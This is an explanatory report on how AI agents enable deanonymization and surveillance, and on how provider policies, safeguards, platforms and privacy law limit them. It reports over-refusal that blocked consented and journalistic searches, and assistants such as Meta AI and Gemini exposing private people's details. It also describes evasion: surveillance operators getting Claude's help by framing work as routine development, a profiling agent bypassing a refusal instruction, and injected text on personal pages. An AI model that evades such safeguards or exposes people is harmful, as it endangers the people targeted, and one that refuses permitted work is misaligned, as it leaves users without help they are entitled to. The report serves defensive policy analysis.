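OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms and uses a model to summarize them, dates the new version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* to November 12. Anthropic's policy covers both direct customers and people who use Claude through another company's product. Its help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of what agents may not do. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has not changed since December 2024.

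| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling | No profiles based on protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances | No aggregating or profiling of private or sensitive information without authorization; no inferring of sensitive attributes | No mention of profiling; no use of personal data without legally required consent |
| Monitoring | No tracking of people's online activity or movements without notice or consent | No monitoring of private or sensitive information without authorization | No tracking or monitoring without consent |
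| Faces | No facial recognition software or websites | No facial recognition databases without consent; no live remote identification in public | No use of biometrics without legally required consent |
| Exceptions | None on the help page | Case by case, for approved partners | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or substantial public benefit |

All three companies forbid monitoring people without their consent, but their policies differ on compiling facts about a person into a profile. OpenAI's main rule protects "private or sensitive information," so it is unclear whether it covers a profile made only of harmless public facts, though OpenAI's ban on inferring sensitive attributes would cover many such profiles. Anthropic's examples prohibit compiling a profile whether or not the facts in it were public. Google's policy, which dates from the year it released its first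 research agent, doesn't directly address compiling profiles.

Some of these rules, read literally, also forbid ordinary journalism. A reporter who has an agent follow a minister's posts is monitoring someone without consent. Google's exceptions plainly allow for such reporting. OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners it has reviewed, and the only example it gives is work for national security, intelligence and law enforcement.

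Such agencies need OpenAI's approval before they use its models for those purposes, and OpenAI's principles prohibit mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic reworded its rules on police use in 2025 but continued to restrict surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. An earlier version of its policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic · Anthropic Usage Policy*, let Anthropic agree different terms with some government customers if it judged the safeguards adequate. A government can therefore ask for an exception, while a freelance reporter mostly has to rely on lenient enforcement.

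Some of the bans restate the law. OpenAI's guidance for customers lists practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits, including certain kinds of social scoring and predicting from a profile alone whether someone will commit a crime. OpenAI's own policy bans both practices everywhere.

### What each control can detect

Providers can restrict access by country before anyone asks a question. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, and it banned the two Iranian surveillance units partly for breaking that rule. The units had been using Claude despite the restriction, as had a Russian group that disguised its location while building software for attack drones. Region checks probably deter casual users more than they deter state agencies.

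Since July 8, 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed the company to ask consumer users to verify their identity, according to IT Question Answer's *Anthropic Updates Privacy Policy to Allow Identity Verification for Claude Users*, a repost of a story from The Register. The policy doesn't say exactly when the company will ask. An identity check could make it harder for someone to come back after a ban, but it can't establish whether the person being searched for agreed to the search. A man searching for his former wife, for example, could pass the check with a valid passport.

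Providers also need to know who is using their models through someone else's service. OpenAI now requires prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. Without such a rule, a provider may see only one business customer when thousands of people it cannot identify are using the model.

Once a conversation begins, the model itself can refuse a request. The request, the earlier messages and any uploaded files are often enough for it to recognize an explicit plan to blackmail someone. It usually can't determine whether the user is lying about the purpose, or see what the same person asked from another account.

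A classifier is a separate program that scores requests or answers and can block them automatically. It can check far more requests and answers than people could read, and the provider can update it without retraining the main model. Anthropic recently introduced classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. Those subjects have a technical vocabulary that few people use for other reasons, whereas someone profiling a neighbor asks ordinary questions about jobs, friends and towns. For surveillance, Anthropic mostly describes detection that looks for the habits of groups it has already caught.

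Investigators can read an account's sessions together, examine its standing instructions and connect it to other accounts. In the Chinese "stability maintenance" cases, for example, Anthropic found that two of the three operations had connected to the internet through the same point. Investigations are slow, and the harm may have happened by the time they are finished. Google also combines automated systems with human review, according to its enforcement help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

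When a provider confirms a violation, it has several options short of a ban. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic could already slow, suspend or end access, and that its new policy adds warnings and limits on use. Google notifies the user and may restrict the account after repeated violations. A warning may be enough for someone who didn't know the rule, but a determined stalker would also learn from it that the company has noticed him.

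Banned users often come back. After closing the accounts behind a political influence operation in Bangladesh, Anthropic said it expected the people responsible to open new ones, so it based its detection on their behavior. OpenAI gave Anthropic the tip that led it to the Kenyan operation, which was about someone who had already returned to OpenAI's service after being removed.

That tip is also an example of sharing indicators, meaning the account names, web addresses and patterns of behavior that can help another company recognize the same group. Anthropic gave indicators from the S2T profiling platform to organizations that track surveillance vendors. Sharing matters because, as OpenAI wrote in February 2026, misuse is seldom confined to one platform, and people may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Each provider sees only part of the activity, which may look harmless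 by itself.

### The refusal record

According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian spyware developer. Its safeguards were less consistent when the work looked like routine web development, and the developer still used Claude to build a program that recorded what victims typed.

The same difference appeared in several other cases. The two Iranian surveillance units got refusals when they asked explicitly for profiling or propaganda, but often got help with the software they needed for surveillance. In the operation to recruit informants in Syria, Claude declined several requests for covert interrogation and large-scale fake personas, but still translated the operator's conversations and wrote his messages. He could evidently approach people and offer them money without the help Claude had refused.

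Anthropic says its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in the "stability maintenance" cases. The model refused one user but later complied. Another operation continued across many sessions without any intervention, which is more worrying because investigators can notice a refusal.

The nine-in-ten figure comes from one case, so it can't be used as a general success rate. Anthropic also chose to write about operations that had made some progress. Its report would leave out a man who asked Claude to find his former wife, was refused and gave up, so it understates how much refusals prevent. It would also leave out a man whose requests looked so ordinary that nobody examined them.

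Refusals also depend heavily on the model, even within the same company. In Chen and colleagues' profiling test, GPT-4o refused far more often than GPT-4.1. Every refusal blocked a search that the scientist being profiled had consented to.

### Why the problem is hard to train away

Deanonymization uses two tasks that also have ordinary uses: summarizing a person's public profile and comparing two texts to see whether the same person wrote both. Recruiters summarize profiles before interviews, teachers compare students' work, and historians compare unsigned letters. Whether the tasks are harmful depends on who the subject is and what the user intends to do, and the user doesn't have to state either in the request.

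A model can learn to withhold instructions for building a bomb, because they are dangerous no matter who receives them. If it learned to withhold every summary of a person, however, it would refuse many recruiters and biographers for each stalker it stopped.

When few users plan serious harm, a classifier that catches most of them can still flag mostly harmless users. Suppose a million accounts use a provider's models to research people in a month, and 100 of them belong to people planning serious harm. A classifier that flags any account used to infer someone's politics catches 90 of the 100. But a tenth of the ordinary users also infer people's politics, for polling, campaigning or coursework, so the classifier flags about 100,000 of them too. Fewer than one in 1,000 flagged accounts belongs to someone planning serious harm.

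In *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*, Pundyk and colleagues at the Citizen Lab recommend that providers look for a combination of tasks instead of obvious keywords. The tasks are monitoring social media, locating people, profiling their vulnerabilities and inferring their politics.

In the invented example, suppose a tenth of ordinary users do each of these four tasks, and that doing one makes a person no likelier to do another. Only one in 10,000 would do all four:

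1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

That is about 100 ordinary accounts. If 80 of the 100 harmful accounts also do all four, the provider has 180 accounts to investigate, which a small team could review, and 44% of them are harmful.

Real tasks overlap more than this. A human-rights investigator may follow a militia's posts, locate its photographs and work out which faction each member supports, which covers three of the four activities. She has much less reason to list which members are in debt or separated from their families, so the profiling of vulnerabilities is probably the most useful part of the signal. The method is suited to detecting organized repression and would miss a man who wants one address. It also works less well when a group divides its work among several AI providers, unless those providers share what they see.

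### Where a ban has no effect

Anthropic's case in Mali shows that a ban can do little once the software exists. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform for the country's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The law requires a court order for some of the records, but the consultant designed the platform so that officers could get a dossier on any phone number without one. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented that Malian security services detained and abducted opposition figures, journalists and activists.

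Anthropic banned the consultant, who could then no longer use Claude to design or repair the platform. The ban didn't affect the platform itself, which runs on local computers with a local model. Most of the platform's data comes from intercepted communications rather than open sources, but a ban also wouldn't affect a finished tool that collected public posts and ran locally.

Others had prepared in similar ways. A weapons team in northern Yemen had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline, without Claude. A Chinese military researcher who was using Claude to write targeting software also ran a model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Neither would have lost everything when Anthropic closed their accounts.

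Open-weight models limit safeguards further. Their developers can train them to refuse, but anyone who downloads a model controls how it runs and can remove its safeguards. The developer can't classify the model's traffic or ban its users' accounts. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, matched the leading closed models at linking accounts on Anthropic's easier tasks, and was among the best at naming the people behind Wen and Li's invented interviews. An agent running on such a model still has to find and retrieve web pages, so search services and sites that hold personal data may be able to limit it when no AI provider can.

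### What imperfect controls still achieve

A control can be useful without stopping everyone. The fraudster in the cost argument, who spent $2 per target on an agent, needed $200 from each victim. If bans and refusals raise his cost to $3 per target, he needs $300 from each victim, and people with less than that to lose are no longer worth targeting.

This effect is limited, because one provider's controls can add at most the cost of switching to the next best option. If a fraudster can run an open-weight model for $3 a target, controls at OpenAI or Anthropic cannot push his cost above $3. Research by hand cost him $60 in the same example, so the providers' controls would restore only a small part of the protection that people had before agents.

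Switching to another provider's model is harder for some users than for others. Someone who only knows how to use a chatbot's app might give up after a refusal, or might open a rival's app a minute later. Nobody has published evidence on which is more common. A group that has built its whole daily routine around one model would have more to rebuild if it switched.

The timing of a ban matters at least as much. Anthropic banned the operator of the S2T platform while the work was still a pilot, but in Mali the ban came after the platform was running. The earlier ban may have protected many people, and the later one few, if any.

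Early detection in the S2T case gave outside investigators new evidence about a company that journalists had first exposed in 2023. Such evidence may make it harder for a vendor to sell to customers who want discretion, even if the vendor moves to a model on its own computers. The case doesn't prove lasting success, though, because S2T could continue with another model, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it has.

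### What the Citizen Lab researchers recommend

Pundyk and colleagues want AI companies to treat repression across borders as a separate category of threat, not as part of domestic surveillance or influence operations. They base this on the UN's guiding principles for business, which expect companies to deal with human-rights harms they are involved in. They ask companies to detect combinations of tasks, disclose more, notify the communities under attack and preserve evidence.

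On disclosure, they praise the detail in Anthropic's report and think that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may face similar operations. The companies have no standard way of reporting these operations, so outsiders can't compare their records. In a simple common format, each company could state how many operations it found, what stage each had reached, which requests its model had refused and whether anyone warned the targets. The figures would still depend on how hard each company had looked.

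Notifying targets is harder. Google and Apple know how to reach their own users and already warn them about state-backed attacks, but someone named in a dossier that Claude compiled may never have opened a Claude account. The researchers therefore recommend warning whole communities, in languages and formats their members understand. A provider could tell Uyghur groups in Turkey, for instance, that somebody has been researching their event venues.

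A general warning of that kind doesn't require the company to track down every person in a file, which would itself mean more profiling. But it may frighten people without telling them what to do. The researchers' interviews found that digital threats had led some people to give up activism, so a vague notice could help the government discourage activists. The warning would have to include practical advice, such as who can help and what to change.

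The researchers want companies to keep detailed records of each incident, including evidence of who was responsible, in case a court needs them later. Digital repression has sometimes led to physical harm, and some of those cases have led to civil lawsuits and criminal investigations, according to *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the anoni.net community's Chinese-language summary. The researchers acknowledge that what a company should keep depends on local law and remains disputed.

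Keeping evidence of misuse creates a risk for the people targeted. If a provider stores a file on a dissident's relatives, debts and movements so that a prosecutor can use it one day, a hacker could steal it or a government could demand it. Providers could reduce that risk by storing only what links an operator to the misuse, though they may not know in advance which details a court will want.

By November 8, the anoni.net community had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI to the commentary. The November policies don't respond to it either. OpenAI's list of changes covers the training of other models, protections for children, high-stakes decisions, government use and services that resell access. ConductAtlas's summary of Anthropic's changes covers weapons, enforcement and verified access for researchers. Neither covers notifying people whom a user has targeted.

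### The costs of tighter controls

Controls that work across sessions require the provider to watch its users. A company can notice that one account monitors posts, locates people and lists their debts only if it keeps a history of the account's activity and lets software or staff examine it. A reporter's history also shows what she is working on and which official her source is afraid of, and an identity check links that history to her legal name. Activists who worry that a government could demand these records have reason to fear both the safeguard and the people it is meant to stop.

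Refusals can also block legitimate searches. GPT-4o refused 30% of searches in Chen and colleagues' test, which is one of the few published measurements of refusals and concerns academics. There is no comparable figure for reporters, human-rights investigators or people who look themselves up. Google and OpenAI let users appeal, but their policies don't include figures on how many appeals succeed. Google's process covers restricted accounts, so it doesn't appear to help someone when the model declines a single question.

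ConductAtlas describes two programs through which Anthropic adjusts its safeguards for verified users, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. A similar program for investigators could reduce wrongful refusals, but it would also let Anthropic, or any provider that copied it, decide who counts as a journalist.

Law enforcement agencies have also felt stifled by Anthropic's limits on surveillance, according to Gizmodo, which cited a report by Semafor. The limits are partly meant to restrict police, because police have more power than a stalker to act on what an agent finds. Still, a limit meant to prevent mass surveillance may slow an officer's search for a missing child.

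If providers tighten their controls sharply, some legitimate users will move to open-weight models. A newsroom with technical staff might prefer that, because no outside company could read its questions. People with harmful aims can switch too, and the provider can then no longer stop them or keep records that might show what they did.

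## What data-holding platforms and privacy law can prevent

When someone runs an agent on their own computer, no provider can refuse their requests, but the agent still needs pages to read. Many of those pages belong to data-holding platforms, which store or publish information about people. Examples include social networks, forums and people-search sites. Platforms can make their pages harder to collect or link together, and lawmakers can require companies to delete records. Both approaches restrict the data itself, so they apply whichever model a searcher uses.

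### Why public data is easy to combine

Chen and colleagues trace the profiles their agent built to six properties of public information:

- Persistence: copies survive in caches, mirrors and archives after the original page has gone.
- Linkability: a shared username, picture or hyperlink connects one person's accounts.
- Readability: software can search material that looks unsearchable, such as writing on a photographed whiteboard.
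- Identifiability: a few details, or one rare username, can single a person out.
- Inferability: likes and follows suggest beliefs that the person never stated.
- Composability: harmless facts from several places add up to something revealing, such as a daily commute.

A platform can take down copies, remove links, strip metadata from files and hide names. It can do much less to stop people from combining data and drawing inferences from it, because that happens in the searcher's software.

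People often have little say over what others publish about them. Chen and colleagues analyzed 2,159 comments on a Chinese student's complaint that their university had published their major and photograph in promotional articles. The student had objected without success, and found that searching for a name and a region was enough to bring up the articles. Commenters most often demanded that schools and platforms ask for consent.

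### Measures at the source

Each measure below raises the cost of a different part of an investigation, and each also costs somebody with a good reason to look.

| Measure | Work it makes dearer | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Collecting pages about many people | Academics who study whole platforms |
| Detection of automated collection | Repeated collection, such as daily monitoring | Web archives and search engines |
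| Limits on bulk export | Matching one person against a whole platform | Researchers and competing companies |
| Private defaults | Finding and reading posts | Reporters, and anyone using ordinary search |
| Removal of metadata | Linking files to people and places | Investigators who verify photographs |
| Fewer links between accounts | Linking one person's accounts | Readers who want to confirm that an account is genuine |

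Rate limits cap how many pages a visitor can open in a given time. Chen and colleagues recommend them but didn't test them, and their other results suggest that limits would barely slow a search for one person. The 96 facts their agent found about each scientist came from about 13 pages, and the agent obeyed each site's rules for automated visitors. A fraudster researching 30,000 strangers would need far more:

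13 × 30,000 = 390,000 pages

If one site held all the pages someone needed and allowed 1,000 a day, collecting more than 365,000 of them would take over a year. In practice the pages are spread across many sites, and each receives only a little of the traffic. Rate limits should therefore work best on a platform that holds most of the information available about its users.

Detection has a similar weakness. A system that copies the same websites every day, like the one at the Chinese state security office, leaves a regular pattern, but an agent that opens a dozen pages about one woman looks much like a curious person. Strict detection would also block web archives and human-rights investigators who need to save a video before a platform removes it.

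Limits on bulk export make it harder to link accounts across platforms. The system that matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts needed all 89,000 candidates in one place. Without such a collection, a searcher depends on a search engine to find the right account. Lermen and colleagues note that for structured data, such as film ratings, researchers have generally found that the only effective defense is not to release it. They think text deserves similar caution, but forums can't easily withhold the posts that people visit to read.

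A platform can also release less detailed data. When testers tried to find named people in the anonymized search records that Google must share with competitors, they succeeded for fewer than one in 1,000. Removing detail also makes the records less useful to those competitors.

Private defaults protect people who never think about their settings, but they also hide posts from investigators, who may have no other witness accounts of an attack. They don't protect people from anyone allowed to see what they share. The operator who sought informants in Syria, for example, copied messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups.

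Files often contain metadata, such as the time and place of a photograph or the author of a document. In one run, Chen and colleagues' agent collected 49 images and 49 PDFs. Seven of the images still carried camera data, sometimes including the location, and 15 of the PDFs revealed their author and the software that produced them. Platforms can remove such data automatically when someone uploads a file, and few users would miss it. But removing metadata hides a photograph's location less reliably than it used to, because Mythos Preview placed 24% of Flickr photographs within a kilometer of where they were taken using only the picture.

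Links between accounts can matter more than any single post. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agent worked out one volunteer's commute and family home. The volunteer's personal homepage linked to a social media account, and the agent followed that link to posts about cafés and weekends away. Without it, the agent would have had to find the account another way, perhaps through a reused username. Platforms can stop connecting a user's profiles without the user's permission, and universities can print initials instead of full names when they announce prizes.

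### Two defenses that failed

Chen and colleagues tested two defenses against their own agent. One was a standing instruction to refuse to profile private individuals or infer sensitive facts about them. They tried it on four models at four stages of the agent's work and counted garbled output as a success for the defense. It still blocked nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations. In the remaining one, it stopped GPT-4o in about 7% of attempts to draw conclusions from several sources.

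Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent presenting each step as routine data processing, such as rating a search result or updating a list. The test provides little evidence about stronger controls, because it examined a standing instruction, one of the easiest safeguards for a provider to add, and not separate classifiers or investigations of whole accounts. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

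The other defense was for people who might be profiled. The researchers added text to personal pages, either instructions for any model reading it to abandon its task or false facts. This disrupted the agent at most 0.23% of the time.

### Removing clues from text

A university that wants to publish interviews, or a person who wants to post anonymously, could first ask a model to remove identifying clues. The simplest version is to remove only direct identifiers. When a model did this in Lermen and colleagues' test on Hacker News, their agent still identified two-thirds of the users. The researchers deliberately left other clues, including the names of people the users knew, so the result doesn't show the best that AI rewriting could achieve.

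The scientists' interviews are a more realistic case because Anthropic had redacted them for publication. Agents still appear to have identified several of the scientists. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier work in which even sophisticated anonymization methods left enough meaning in a text to identify its author.

Rewriting can disguise a person's style, but the content often identifies them. A scientist who describes her experiment in an interview may have published the same experiment under her own name. If readers can still learn from the rewritten interview what she did, an agent could match it to the publication.

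The resident of a city of one million from the earlier example gave away three details, which together left about one match. Suppose a model makes each detail ten times more common, for instance by changing "night nurse at the children's hospital" to "works in health care":

1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/5 = 1,000

She is now one of about 1,000 people. But if her posts contain three more independent details, each shared by one resident in ten, the number falls back to about one. The model would have to blur those details as well, and it can't predict which ones an agent will be able to check. Each detail it blurs also makes the text less informative. Rewriting doesn't change copies of the original that other people have saved.

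### Assistants built into platforms

Limits on automated collection are designed for outside searchers, but many platforms now have their own assistants that can read users' posts. Chen and colleagues say they reviewed ten such platforms, though their results list eleven. They gave each platform's assistant ten usernames and asked for profiles. Eight assistants answered directly, Weibo's answered indirectly, and Reddit's and WeChat's declined.

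All eleven platforms offered a way to opt out of data use. Five said they used people's data to train or run models, and most of the others didn't say whether they did. The researchers reported the problem to the nine platforms whose assistants had produced profiles. Five replied, and only Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, indicated that it planned to act.

Facebook and Instagram were not among the eleven. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a mother in Utah who posted a video of herself and one of her young daughters singing in a car. She had never published her daughters' names on the account. Under the video on Facebook, Meta AI suggested asking who the child passenger was. When she selected the question, the assistant named both daughters. It then suggested asking their ages and answered from birthday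 posts and birth announcements, including one by their grandmother.

In every earlier example, somebody had to decide to look for a person, but here the assistant suggested the question and answered it. The mother's caution didn't help, because for years relatives had been posting the facts she left out. Rate limits wouldn't have helped either, since they don't apply to the platform's own software. But she was looking at her own post, so her experience doesn't show whether a stranger would have received the same suggestions or answers.

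Chatbots can also expose people whom nobody is looking for. In May 2026, MIT Technology Review published Eileen Guo's report on chatbots that gave out private phone numbers. *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, Monitor's Slovenian translation, describes how a stranger messaged an Israeli software developer for help with a payment app after Google's Gemini listed his number as the app's customer service line. The developer searched for his number and found that someone had posted it on a local question-and-answer site in 2015.

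Experts told Guo that the models most likely picked up such numbers in training, but that it was hard to establish exactly how. In another of Guo's cases, Gemini revealed a University of Washington researcher's number that had appeared only in connection with a technology workshop, according to apd.cat's *Requests to delete AI data grow 400%*. The problem continued into the autumn. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that a Spanish engineer was contacted at least eight times in three months by people trying to reach pharmacies and other businesses.

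Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) points out that American cities once delivered a book of nearly everyone's numbers and addresses to every home, so phone numbers weren't always secret. But unlike the phone book, which listed each number under its owner's name, Gemini gave the developer's number to people trying to reach a payment company.

Nobody knows how often this happens. DeleteMe, a company that removes customers' data from the internet, told Guo that customer inquiries about generative AI had risen by 400% in seven months, to a few thousand. The company profits from such worries, and the figure counts concerned customers, not confirmed disclosures.

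### How EU law treats profiles made from public data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data even when it is public. It defines personal data as any information about a person who can be identified "directly or indirectly," and profiling as automated processing that evaluates things like a person's health, interests or movements. A company that profiles people from their public posts needs a legal basis. It generally has to tell them it is doing so, and they can object or ask for erasure, though there are exceptions. Stricter rules cover data about health, politics, sexual orientation and similar matters, unless the person has clearly made the information public.

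Under the GDPR, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that people are reasonably likely to use, taking cost and time into account. Cheaper agents can therefore bring more data under the law. An interview that would have taken an investigator weeks to trace might once have counted as anonymous, but that is much harder to argue when an agent can trace it for $4. Chen and colleagues argue that the GDPR and California's privacy law still depend on explicit identifiers. This is a fair criticism of organizations that delete the names from a file and call it anonymous, but it understates what the GDPR covers.

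The GDPR can also cover inferred facts. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a Lithuanian case that publishing the name of an official's partner could amount to processing data about sexual orientation, because readers could infer the official's orientation from the name. An agent that infers someone's politics from the accounts they follow raises much the same issue.

Privacy law is harder to enforce than its definitions suggest. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million over a database of faces copied from public web pages. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the GDPR didn't apply. The GDPR also exempts "purely personal or household" activity, so a man who looks up his former partner for his own use may be exempt, although laws against stalking and harassment still apply.

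The GDPR does not cover national security. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, found that the UK exempts its intelligence agencies from many rules even when it regulates AI. The campaign group believes that agencies use AI to map relationships, track movements and identify targets. It inferred this from leaks, procurement notices and public statements, so it is less certain about these uses than about the exemptions.

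### California's deletion system

Under California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, residents can use one request to ask hundreds of data brokers to delete their data. According to *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (“DROP”) Update and Presentation* (2025), from the state privacy agency CalPrivacy, the law defines a data broker as a business that knowingly collects and sells the personal information of people with whom it has no direct relationship. CalPrivacy opened DROP in January 2026. Since August 1, brokers have had to collect new requests from the platform at least every 45 days and delete matching records.

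CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that over 550,000 people had signed up by the beginning of October. This is about 1.4% of California's 39 million residents. Of those who signed up, 99% had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. CalPrivacy describes these as results from the first three months, though brokers had started processing requests only in August.

The results depend on self-reporting by more than 650 brokers. The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked readers in June to help test whether brokers comply, and independent audits don't begin until 2028. But the penalty for ignoring requests is $200 per request per day, according to Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?*, so a broker that processed none of the 550,000 requests could in theory owe $110 million for a single day.

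DROP turns each phone number, email address or other identifier that a person enters into a scrambled code. Brokers scramble the identifiers in their own records the same way and look for identical codes. If a broker knows someone only by an identifier that person didn't enter, there is no match, and JD Supra's *Getting Ready to Use the DROP* explains that the broker then has nothing to delete. Rosemblat and Andrusov (2026), in *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Update*, report that only a third of requests by mid-July included a device or vehicle identifier. Brokers that track phones by advertising codes will therefore fail to recognize many people.

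Under California's Delete Act, a data broker that matches the identifiers in a deletion request to its records must delete all data connected with that person, including inferences, unless an exemption applies (JD Supra, *California Finalizes Delete Act Regulations Enabling One-click Data Deletion*). This covers a guess about someone's religion or income if the broker has stored it with a matching record. It doesn't cover a conclusion that an agent has yet to draw from public posts, because no record of it exists. The person running the agent also isn't a data broker unless they sell what they find.

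The law has two other limits that leave plenty of data for agents to read. It lets brokers keep publicly available information, such as facts from public records, so a people-search site may still list an address from a property register. It also doesn't treat a social network as a broker of its own users' data, because the network deals with them directly.

The Delete Act may still reduce what governments can buy. Some registered brokers disclosed selling data to law enforcement agencies or governments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*. Deleting a record from one of those brokers prevents an agency from buying it there without a warrant, but doesn't retrieve copies already sold.

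### What individuals can and cannot do

Asking publishers to take pages down worked better for Chen and colleagues' volunteers than either of the technical defenses. The agent's results identified the pages that exposed the volunteers, and the researchers helped them send erasure requests with that evidence. Publishers removed original pages, and copies disappeared too. The paper doesn't give the number of requests or refusals, so the success rate is unknown.

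People can also use a different username on each site, remove links between accounts they want to keep apart, and ask relatives not to name their children online. Several volunteers started separating their accounts after seeing what the agent had found. Californians can add more identifiers to a DROP request to improve the chance of a match.

They have much less control over court files, old university newsletters and whatever a model has memorized. All the volunteers said they could not control the information about them, even though some later had pages removed. Precautions help most with future posts. A person who has used one pseudonym for ten years can switch to a new one, but anyone who copied the old posts still has them.
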